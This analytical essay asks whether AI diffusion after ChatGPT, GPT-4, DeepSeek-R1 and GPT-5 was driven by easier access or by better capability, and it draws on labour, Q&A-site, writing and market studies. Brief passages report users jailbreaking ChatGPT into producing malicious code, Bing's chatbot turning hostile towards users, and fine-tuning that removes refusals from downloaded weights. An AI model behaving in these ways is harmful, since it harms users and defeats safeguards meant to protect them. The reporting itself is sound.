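The people who built ChatGPT agreed that little of the technology was new. Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT's raw capabilities on standard benchmarks did not differ substantially from those of earlier models, but that it was "more accessible and usable". Leike described it as a version of a system that OpenAI had already had for some time, though he thought making it do what people wanted was real progress. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, said in an interview for the venture capital firm a16z that the API and ChatGPT offered fundamentally the same technology, with RLHF as perhaps a small difference.

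OpenAI's decision to release followed from this view. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the team did not think of ChatGPT as a completely new risk, because GPT-3.5 was already in use and they considered it safe enough. Staff and outside groups tried to make the model misbehave, and trusted users tested it for some months. The unwanted outputs they found also occurred with GPT-3.5. Schulman's main concern was that the model made things up, but in what he called limited evaluations, it seemed somewhat more factual and safer than other available models, so OpenAI went ahead.

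This reasoning compares one model with another, so it is little help in predicting what happens when a thousand times as many people use a model about as safe as the last one. If the rate of harmful answers halves and the number of conversations rises a thousandfold, users will receive 500 times as many harmful answers. OpenAI could estimate the capability increment before the launch by running tests, but it had no comparable test for the accessibility increment, and its best forecast was a betting pool. According to the article that Willison quotes, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise ChatGPT had launched.

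Much of what OpenAI learned from mass use was which faults were urgent. Agarwal said that ChatGPT's popularity had made known problems critical. The company already knew, for example, that people could talk the model out of its restrictions, which is called jailbreaking. In the weeks after the launch, staff went through the worst examples users had found, including malicious code for stealing credit card numbers. They added successful jailbreaks to the training data and had one chatbot attack another to generate more. Some things also surprised the team. Schulman had underestimated how much people would probe the chatbot's politics, and said that OpenAI could have chosen some of its training data better if it had known.

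OpenAI had wanted feedback from a much smaller group. Murati said the company had already trained GPT-4 and planned to spend six months making it safer. ChatGPT was supposed to help by collecting comments from researchers, and in the week before the launch OpenAI worried that it was not good enough. By a strict definition, ChatGPT's capability increment was negative, because the company already had a better system. The increment was positive only relative to what outsiders could use.

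### Why it spread

Altman said that OpenAI had kept telling developers to build a chat product on its models, and that he had expected someone to do it. He thought the necessary pieces had been there for a while. Nobody had succeeded, perhaps partly because OpenAI's own rules had long discouraged open-ended chatbots, as the designer of Samantha found out in 2021. The builders couldn't fully explain the response to ChatGPT either, and Leike told Heaven he would love to understand it better.

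Paul Christiano and Oliver Habryka argued about the cause in January 2023. Christiano had led early work on RLHF at OpenAI and had just published a defence of that research. He wrote that RLHF mattered little for making AI profitable, since training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. Habryka, head of the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, replied that ChatGPT had just become a sensation and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. The underlying question was whether safety researchers had sped up the race they were worried about.

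Christiano gave three other reasons for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to converse with users, whereas the API models were for developers. It was also much easier to access. And most people had not noticed the progress since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 had been, so the first two changes exposed a large gap between what they thought the models could do and what the models could actually do. On this account, ChatGPT revealed a capability overhang, the gap between what existing AI systems can do and what people use them for. Christiano thought the surprise would have come anyway, probably with GPT-4, and that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good dialogues.

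Habryka doubted that. He argued that writing enough good dialogues would have been harder, and that OpenAI would have had less control over details such as keeping the chatbot away from controversial statements. He saw such statements as the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that their biggest problem was that their underlying models were much weaker.

The benchmark results support Christiano's view, since Ye and colleagues found little difference between the best model without RLHF and the first one with it. But another participant objected that average scores on tame test questions are poor evidence of how a model behaves when people try to make it misbehave. A company with a reputation to protect may care more about the worst answers than about the average one. Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became hostile towards some of its users in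 February 2023. He thought Microsoft had probably trained it without RLHF, and that the result was not commercially viable. If he was right, the example is good evidence for his side, but he was guessing from outside the company about how the chatbot had been trained.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because both men accepted that a model that only continued text would not have won over the public. They disagreed about whether a cheaper kind of post-training would have been good enough, and nobody tested this. OpenAI could have done so in the spring of 2022 by offering text-davinci-002, which had no RLHF, through the same kind of free page.

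### The other chatbots of 2022

Meta's BlenderBot 3 suggests that easy access alone does not explain ChatGPT's success. Meta released it before ChatGPT, in August 2022, on a free web page for adults in the United States. It had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3, and could search the internet. Within days, users had got it to generate antisemitic conspiracy theories and claims that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. It never attracted an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's. Because its base model was roughly as good as the GPT-3 of 2020, BlenderBot 3 is the closest there is to a test of a free chat window without the later capability gain. The restriction to the United States makes the test imperfect, but a country of over 300 million people is large enough for a product to become very popular.

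Meta tried again in mid-November with Galactica, a model that it had trained on scientific papers and could write summaries and encyclopedia articles. Scientists soon found that it wrote convincing nonsense, some with invented references. Meta closed the public demo after three days, two weeks before ChatGPT appeared. ChatGPT also invented facts, and OpenAI said so on the first day. Galactica is weak evidence about public demand, because it closed quickly and was never meant for general conversation. But it suggests that people forgive errors more easily in a chatbot that its developer presents as an experiment than in a model promoted as a tool for science.

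Google, by contrast, kept its conversational model LaMDA mostly to itself after announcing it in 2021. It let a limited number of people try a few narrow demonstrations, so nobody outside Google could say how the public would have received the full system. LaMDA may also have been less useful than ChatGPT. TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, an automatic summary of an interview with Schulman, records his impression that LaMDA and Google's earlier chatbot Meena took on personas for fun and were not much use for practical work such as restructuring code.

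Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, provides the closest example of a good assistant that the public could not use. According to Christiano, it had trained an assistant very similar to ChatGPT long before ChatGPT came out and used it only for research. Anthropic deliberately avoided publicity, although it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money, and hardly anyone outside the field heard of the assistant.

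The most informative comparison may be with text-davinci-003, because OpenAI released it in the same week as ChatGPT and from the same family of models. It did as well as the later chat model on most of the benchmarks that Ye and colleagues used. Programmers and people who knew about the Playground could use it immediately. The technology press reported on it, but then almost everyone was talking about ChatGPT.

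These cases fit the idea of a quality threshold for free chatbots. BlenderBot 3 seems to have been below it, while ChatGPT and perhaps Anthropic's assistant were above it. The threshold has at least two parts. The model must be useful for enough ordinary tasks, and it must follow a conversation without embarrassing its owner too often. The first came largely from the stronger base model and the second largely from post-training. Once a model had passed both, how many people discovered this depended on access. Nobody can say exactly where the threshold was, because the cases are few and differ in marketing and timing. But if the small last step carried the model over the second part, it may have mattered more than its benchmark scores suggest. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversational training data had turned out to have a big positive effect.

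### The effect on investment and timelines

Heaven reported that by March 2023, OpenAI had signed a multibillion-dollar deal with Microsoft and investors were rushing into language models. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT's release had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities research, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

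Christiano at first found the $10 billion totally unreasonable. He thought other products and models also explained OpenAI's valuation, and that much of the money would have arrived a little later anyway. The disagreement narrowed once Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of that, and Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size. Another participant thought the total was inflated, because if four large companies accounted for $200 billion of it, each would be spending enough to employ about 55,000 people on AI.

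Christiano also guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks sooner as a result, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka's figure was higher because he believed that money attracted by ChatGPT would go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment, and because he saw a small chance that the race between companies would have a very large effect. He was more worried about the number of companies that now wanted to compete, including Google and Microsoft, than about the lost time. He expected these companies to be less careful than the existing leaders and to make regulation harder. These are rough personal estimates, and nobody can check them against a world without ChatGPT.

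Christiano thought it reasonable to call the launch of ChatGPT a very destructive decision. He wrote elsewhere that critics should object when a company generates hype for its own advantage, as OpenAI may have done, but not when safety research happens to improve a product. He considered Anthropic's quiet use of its assistant a reasonable example to follow. The two companies' choices differed almost entirely in how much access they gave the public.

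If Christiano was right that GPT-4 would have closed the gap anyway, ChatGPT brought the public's surprise forward by only three and a half months. That assumes OpenAI would still have given GPT-4 a chat window. Without the reaction to ChatGPT, OpenAI might have sold GPT-4 mainly to programmers, as it had done with every language model since GPT-3, and most people might still not have noticed what these models could do.

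## GPT-4: a larger capability increment with a smaller change in access

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. It was much more capable than GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, but most people could use it only by paying. ChatGPT had greatly widened access but added little capability. People's behavior after each release therefore roughly indicates which increment they were responding to.

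### The gain over GPT-3.5

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the two models on standard benchmarks and on exams written for people.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions in 57 subjects) | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| GSM-8K (grade-school maths) | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |
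| AP Calculus BC (graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| AP English Literature (graded 1 to 5) | 2 | 2 |

GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes as GPT-3.5 on MMLU. Its GSM-8K score may overstate its ability, because OpenAI had included some of that benchmark's practice problems in GPT-4's training data. The gains were uneven. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on several writing exams, and both ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming.

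Unlike ChatGPT's improvements, these owed little to post-training. On multiple-choice exam questions, the GPT-4 base model did as well on average as the version with RLHF. An expert therefore probably could not have got the same results from GPT-3.5 with a carefully worded prompt, so GPT-4 was a capability increment by the earlier rule of thumb. The difference was easier to miss in everyday requests. When OpenAI showed raters unlabeled answers from both models to 5,214 prompts from ChatGPT and API users, the raters preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time.

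OpenAI had seen part of the gain coming. It trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation in training, L is the model's final error in predicting text, and a, b and c are constants. Extrapolated to GPT-4, the curve predicted its error accurately from models that had needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on most of HumanEval in a similar way, though it found some other abilities hard to forecast.

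The most famous result came from the Uniform Bar Exam, a test for new lawyers in much of the United States. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, in the top 10% of test takers, and that GPT-3.5 scored 213, in the bottom 10%. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that 298 is near the 90th percentile only among February test takers, most of whom had failed the exam the previous July. The score was at about the 68th percentile among July test takers, the 62nd among first-time test takers, and the 48th among those who passed. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who made the original estimate reject this conclusion.

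The correction changes how GPT-4 compares with lawyers, but not its 85-point lead over GPT-3.5. The exact size of that lead is uncertain because Martínez also questioned how the essays were graded, though he still called it an impressive leap. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023), a smaller independent test, found a more modest gain. GPT-4 scored 24 points out of 40 on a university exam, level with the average student and 3.5 points above GPT-3.5. The graders knew which answers were GPT-4's.

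### Who could use GPT-4

People who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could use GPT-4 from the first day, with a cap on messages. Other ChatGPT users stayed on GPT-3.5. Programmers had to join a waiting list to use GPT-4 through the API. Those OpenAI admitted paid $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, compared with $2 per million for either with the GPT-3.5 chat model.

People could also use GPT-4 for free through the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which had launched on 7 February with its own waiting list. On the day of GPT-4's release, Microsoft confirmed that the chatbot had been running on an early version of the model, so some people had used GPT-4 for five weeks without knowing it. OpenAI did not give free ChatGPT users a model of this class until it released GPT-4o in May 2024.

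### What the two dates can separate

If people changed their behaviour because access became easier, the change should begin in the weeks after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, rather than after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, as it should if they were waiting for a better model. Few releases offer such a clear contrast, but the comparison has several weaknesses.

People take time to discover a tool and form a habit, so some of ChatGPT's effect will show up after GPT-4's release. Some people used GPT-4 through Bing's chatbot before its official release. On 1 March OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5 in the API by 90%, a third accessibility increment that fell between the other two. Most people could not use GPT-4 for free, so a weak response to it would not show that they were indifferent to better models.

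### Questions on Stack Overflow

The most closely dated evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) estimated how many visitors it would have had without ChatGPT, using a combination of other popular websites whose traffic had closely tracked its own. Actual traffic fell about 12% below that estimate, or a million visitors a day. They also found that the number of questions on 50 popular topics was markedly lower than in the same months a year earlier. Their data on questions end in mid-March 2023, so almost all of that decline happened before GPT-4's release.

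del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, followed the site until the end of May. They compared weekly posts with those on four similar sites: a Russian and a Chinese site for programmers, and two English-language sites for mathematicians. Posts on Stack Overflow began a steady decline relative to the others about eight weeks after ChatGPT's launch, in late January. By the end of April the gap had reached about 25%, where it stabilised. The raw count fell from about 60,000 posts a week to 40,000 in six months.

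The monthly figures in *An exploratory analysis of Community-based Question-Answering Platforms and GPT-3-driven Generative AI* (2024) also begin to fall in February. The decline was therefore well under way before OpenAI released GPT-4, and it levelled off about six weeks afterwards. GPT-4 may still have added to the decline during those six weeks, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not estimate the effect of its release separately.

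Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming sites and with mathematics sites. Programmers in Russia and China had similar problems but less access to ChatGPT, which was officially unavailable there. Mathematicians had access, but the free ChatGPT was bad at advanced mathematics. Stack Overflow lost activity relative to these sites, and the result held when the researchers left out the Russian and Chinese ones. People seem to have stopped posting where ChatGPT was both available and good enough to answer their questions.

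Even then, some habits did not change. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, perhaps because people also go there for company. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) examined requests for information, for which a chatbot should be the closest substitute, and ruled out a decline of more than 3.4%.

Better models may have mattered more over a longer period. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 Python programming questions posted between 2020 and 2025. The share of basic questions fell from about a third before ChatGPT to under 7% three years after its release, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. This could have happened because each new model could answer harder questions than the last, leaving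 only the hardest for other people. It could also have happened because the same programmers slowly got used to asking a chatbot first. The data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Freelance work

In *AI and Jobs*, Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023) estimated the effects of the two releases separately. They used work histories from a large online platform to match freelancers in exposed fields with similar freelancers in construction design, where ChatGPT was of little use. They compared the number of jobs each group accepted between May and October 2022 with the number between January and October 2023. Over the whole period, translators accepted 9% fewer jobs than expected from the comparison group and earned about 30% less. Web developers accepted about 6% more jobs than expected.

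Qiao and colleagues then split the later period at GPT-4's release. The table converts some of their estimates for the number of jobs into approximate percentages.

| Field | Change after ChatGPT | Further change after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | −7% | −2% |
| Business writing | −4% | −4% |
| Web development | +6% | 0% |
| Information security | +11% | −6% |
| Photography | +15% | +10% |

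The first release had a statistically significant effect at the 5% level in 12 of the 13 fields they studied, and the second in three. The first effect was also larger in 12 fields, even though the method probably overstates GPT-4's effect. If more clients were discovering the free chatbot during the spring and summer, the analysis would attribute part of the effect of that growth to the later release. Translators' losses, for example, were visible in January and deepened from April, and Qiao and colleagues suggest that employers needed time to work out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator.

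The gains are harder to believe than the losses, because photographers gained the most and it is not obvious why a text chatbot would bring them more work. Perhaps construction designers had a bad year, which would make every other field look better by comparison. The losses in translation and writing would then be larger than estimated.

Qiao and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory about capability. As AI improves, it lets freelancers do each job more cheaply, but it also lets more clients do without them. In their model, a fraction a of a job's tasks can be done by AI, a freelancer's cost is (1 − a)c, and the size of the market is S(a), which shrinks at a growing rate as a rises. Freelancers benefit from better AI until the point where

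S′(a) + c = 0

and lose from any improvement after that. On this theory, GPT-3.5 had already passed the point for translation, and GPT-4 passed it for information security, financial planning, customer service and law. The evidence for these later reversals is thin, because none of them was significant at the 5% level.

Other studies also found that exposed freelancers lost work, but their estimates of how much differ. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study that found writers on the platform Upwork got 2% fewer jobs a month. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites a 21% fall in postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate, relative to more manual work. *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that the amount of work in exposed fields fell faster than the number of freelancers, so more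 people bid for each remaining job. Some freelancers used ChatGPT to move into programming, which paid better, and highly rated freelancers did this most.

### Machine-assisted writing

Text offers another record of when people began to use chatbots, because language models overuse certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) counted words in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts published since 2010. They compared each word's frequency in 2024 with a projection from its frequency in 2021 and 2022. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as projected. By combining many such words, they concluded that scientists had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024.

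A follow-up by Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, shows how to get from word counts to a share of papers. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts, while the earlier trend predicted 33%. Suppose that every abstract written with a model's help contained the word. The share β of such abstracts would then satisfy

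0.50 = (1 − β) × 0.33 + β

which gives β = 0.25. Since models do not always use "these", the true share must be higher, and rarer words used together bring the estimate closer to it. For full papers, Holzwarth and colleagues arrived at 19% in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 89% in December 2025.

These studies are better at measuring how far the habit spread than what started it. Papers often appear months after they are written, so the publication date is a poor guide to which model was available when a paper was written. Kobak and colleagues also note that their method cannot distinguish one model's influence from another's.

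Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, studied texts that people publish faster, including 687,241 complaints to a US financial regulator, 537,413 company press releases and 304 million job adverts. They estimated how much of each month's text a language model had written or heavily edited.

In complaints, the estimate rose from 1.5%, the method's false positive rate, to 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. On one press release service, it peaked at 24.3% in December 2023 and then stayed about level. In job adverts from small firms, it reached 6% to 10% by July 2023.

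The surge in complaints and press releases began three to four months after ChatGPT's launch, in March 2023 or shortly before. GPT-4 came out that March, so the timing fits a delayed response to ChatGPT and a prompt response to GPT-4 equally well. A delayed response to ChatGPT seems more likely, because GPT-3.5 could already write a good letter, and a person complaining to a regulator about a bank charge had little reason to pay $20 for a better one. But Liang and colleagues could not see which model anyone used.

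They also could not tell whether use had stopped growing in late 2023 or newer models had become harder to detect. Holzwarth and colleagues found that use in scientific papers grew steadily until the end of 2025, which suggests that newer models were harder to detect, or at least shows that the plateau was not universal.

### Italy's ban

In Italy, access changed without any change in the models. On 31 March 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, objecting to how the company had collected its training data and to the lack of age checks. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding an age check and new privacy options.

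*Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) summarises a study that compared programmers in Italy with those in France and Austria, where ChatGPT remained available. During Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian programmers became less likely to release new software on a given day. A general slowdown in the software industry would have affected all three countries, so the loss of access is the most plausible cause. The release of a new model cannot isolate the effect of access as well, because it also changes what people with access can do.

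Many Italians probably got around the ban, since research cited by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues shows a jump in the use of VPNs and Tor, which hide a user's location. The measured effect would then be smaller than that of a complete loss of access. But people who suddenly lose a tool may be worse off for a while than if they had never relied on it. The ban also removed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from ChatGPT together, so its effect cannot be used to determine how much the better model was worth to those who paid.

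### What experts and governments responded to

Institutions affected by the public's use of chatbots reacted before GPT-4 came out. Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its launch. In January 2023, New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks because pupils could use it to do their homework. A model that only programmers could use would have caused neither problem, even if it had been much better.

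Many AI researchers responded more strongly to GPT-4. Researchers at Microsoft who had tested it before its release wrote that it could reasonably be seen as an early, incomplete version of AGI. On 22 March, eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research. No major developer announced a pause.

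The letter was about capability increments. Its signatories wanted society to have time to adapt to the systems it already had, and they did not ask OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT or restrict GPT-4. They quoted OpenAI's own suggestion to limit computing power for new models and argued that it was time to do so.

Different government bodies responded to different increments. Italy's regulator was worried about personal data and children, concerns that grow with the number of users. The White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, and those about particular models covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other best models then available. Sam Altman had also demonstrated GPT-4 to some American lawmakers in Congress that January, before the public saw it.

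To some extent, the public reacted to access and experts to capability, but the two reactions were connected. Without ChatGPT's popularity, a letter about training runs would probably have received far less attention. The release dates may also have made progress look faster than it was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, but someone who saw two surprising products within four months could easily conclude that capability had jumped over one winter.

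### Whether diffusion sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason why access and habit might matter more than capability. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI models, the development of useful products, and the slower process in which people and organisations change how they work. They expect this last step to take decades in many fields, as it did with electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers.

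On this view, a better exam score has little immediate effect on a profession. Martínez similarly points out that the bar exam's multiple-choice questions do not resemble a lawyer's daily tasks. Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), after much more progress in AI. They call the technology transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the pace of its effects will depend largely on how quickly people and organisations change.

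The events of 2023 support part of this argument. GPT-4 did not produce a comparable second break in the freelance data, and Stack Overflow was losing posts before the model's release. However, the delays were much shorter than with electricity. Programmers changed their habits within about two months, and scientists went from hardly using language models in their papers to using them in nearly nine out of ten within about three years. Electricity required factories to be rebuilt, while the new tool ran on computers people already owned.

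Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such comparisons that trying a chatbot is much cheaper than buying an early personal computer, and that user counts don't show how little many people use the chatbots. In Holzwarth and colleagues' figures, a paper counts as machine-assisted even if a model polished only one paragraph. One person could also make each of the fast changes without asking anyone, whereas a hospital that wants to let AI make diagnoses must deal with regulators, insurers and its own staff.

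Fast adoption is still a problem for the argument, because people can take up a tool long before institutions adapt to it. Holzwarth and colleagues note that many scientists ignore existing guidelines on language models and often do not disclose that they used one. Slower adoption would have given journals time to prepare, but they had to write and enforce rules for a practice that was already common. Some harmful uses require even less organisational change, since a fraudster can use a better model without reorganising a company.

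AI-led research could also shorten the delay, because an AI company can use its newest model on its own research without waiting for customers, schools or regulators. If that speeds up the research enough, the next systems may be able to do whole jobs instead of single tasks, and employers would have less to reorganise. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take automated AI research seriously but do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap persists, automated research will move fastest where a computer can verify the result, while work that depends on judgement or other people's consent will still change slowly.

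## DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5: reasoning models reach people who do not pay

The next large gain in language models after GPT-4 came from reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. The gain was in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI (2024) reported that a forthcoming version scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT.

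Like GPT-4, o1 was a capability increment for people who paid, and even they had limited access. Subscribers to ChatGPT's paid plans at first got 30 messages a week with o1-preview, and only developers in the API's highest usage tier could build on it. OpenAI also cautioned that GPT-4o would remain better for many common tasks, because o1-preview could not yet browse the web or read uploaded files.

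In 2025 two releases brought reasoning models to people who do not pay. The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 in January, and a week later its app was the most downloaded free app in the United States. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August. Its chief executive then said that, on a typical day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users had been using the reasoning models OpenAI already offered.

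### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, but DeepSeek published its own. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they started from DeepSeek-V3, the language model that the company had released in December 2024, and gave it questions with answers that a program could check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt earned a reward r for a correct final answer and a tidy format, and the researchers calculated its advantage over the rest of the group:

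A = (r − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then made attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

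Nobody showed the model how to reason, but during training its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check its steps and try other approaches. This first version was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so DeepSeek trained the final R1 with readable examples and further rounds of rewards.

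### R1 compared with o1

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 49.9% | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 38.8% | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 16.0% | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because the o1 API was hard to reach from mainland China. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, o1 scored higher than R1 on six of the 11 results that DeepSeek gave for both models. Epoch AI suspected that o1 was slightly better overall, since developers tend to publish the benchmarks that suit their own models. R1 therefore added almost nothing to the best that AI could do. But someone who had only used the free GPT-4o went from a model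 that scored 9% on AIME to one that scored 80%.

The models differed much more in price than in their scores. DeepSeek charged programmers $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this difference to OpenAI's profit margins and thought DeepSeek was selling close to cost.

Ordinary users could use R1 for free on DeepSeek's website or in its app. They could also read its reasoning, whereas OpenAI hid the reasoning of its own models. Anyone could download the weights under a licence that allows commercial use, but running R1 takes a quarter of a million dollars' worth of processors, the same as V3, because the two models share an architecture. DeepSeek therefore trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions by its reasoning models. The smallest can run on a laptop.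 According to DeepSeek (2025), the two largest were about as good as o1-mini, OpenAI's cheaper reasoning model.

The app had safeguards that the downloadable weights lacked. DeepSeek checks messages on its own service against a list of keywords and has V3 review suspicious conversations. A downloaded copy has no such filter unless its user builds one, and further training can remove the model's own refusals. DeepSeek could learn from faults that app users found, but it could not repair copies that people had already downloaded. The adaptation buffer for reasoning was short, because R1 came only a little over four months after o1-preview.

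### What caused the shock

By the morning of Monday 27 January, DeepSeek had replaced ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US chart of free apps (Michigan Public, 2025). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training and running AI, lost 17% of its value that day. heise online's *DeepSeek hype* puts the loss at almost $600 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company in US stock market history.

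One explanation is that investors reacted to the sudden popularity of a free product. The timing supports it. R1's scores, prices and weights had been public since 20 January, and V3's training cost since December. V3, which came from the same Chinese company and also had downloadable weights, caused no comparable fall. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of mainstream attention to 27 January, a week after specialists had noticed the model. The main news that weekend was the number of people installing the app.

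But the app may only have prompted investors to look at older information, and the pattern of losses suggests how they interpreted it. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares the episode with the July 2026 release of Kimi K3 by another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 also performed nearly as well as the best American models, but Moonshot AI charged similar prices for it.

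| Change in share price or index | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Zhipu AI (Chinese developer) | No data | −35.1% |

Nvidia's shares fell further than Microsoft's or Alphabet's in January 2025. According to Taboga, investors took R1 as evidence that good models needed far fewer chips than they had assumed. If they had mainly feared that a free chatbot would take users from American ones, Microsoft and Alphabet should have fallen furthest. Wider use of AI would normally increase demand for Nvidia's chips.

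This belief rested on a figure of $5.6 million, which Fortune (2025) reported that day as what DeepSeek said it had spent developing its model. The figure covered only the computation for V3's final training run, not earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI checked it against the number of chips and the amount of data and found it plausible. It was far below the $79 million that Stanford University's AI Index had estimated for training GPT-4. Guo and colleagues later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, but investors didn't have that number in January.

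The Kimi K3 comparison suggests that a strong Chinese competitor was not enough to cause the crash. Nvidia fell much less in 2026, and rival Chinese developers had the heaviest losses in Taboga's comparison. The evidence is limited, because a strong Chinese model was no longer a surprise by then, and a general fall in chip shares and fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices on those days. Taboga does not treat the figures as estimates of cause and effect.

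Investors also appear to have seen some value in cheaper access. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary draft, compared American companies that had discussed generative AI with investors in 2023 and 2024 with companies that mostly had not. Over the six trading days to 28 January, the first group gained about 1.2% relative to the second. The effect was stronger among companies that were short of money or had secrets to protect, which would benefit most from a cheap model they could run themselves. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%.

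Access best explains why so many people installed the app, and probably why the crash came when it did, while training cost best explains why Nvidia lost the most. The fear that demand for AI chips would fall proved wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Taboga reports that demand did not decline and that use of both open-weight and closed models grew.

### How GPT-5 chose for its users

OpenAI responded within days of the crash. It cut prices and released another reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) records. Free users of ChatGPT could try o3-mini by switching on an option called "Reason". From then on, people could use reasoning without paying OpenAI, but they had to know that it was there and when it would help. Subscribers chose from a menu of models with names such as GPT-4o, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1.

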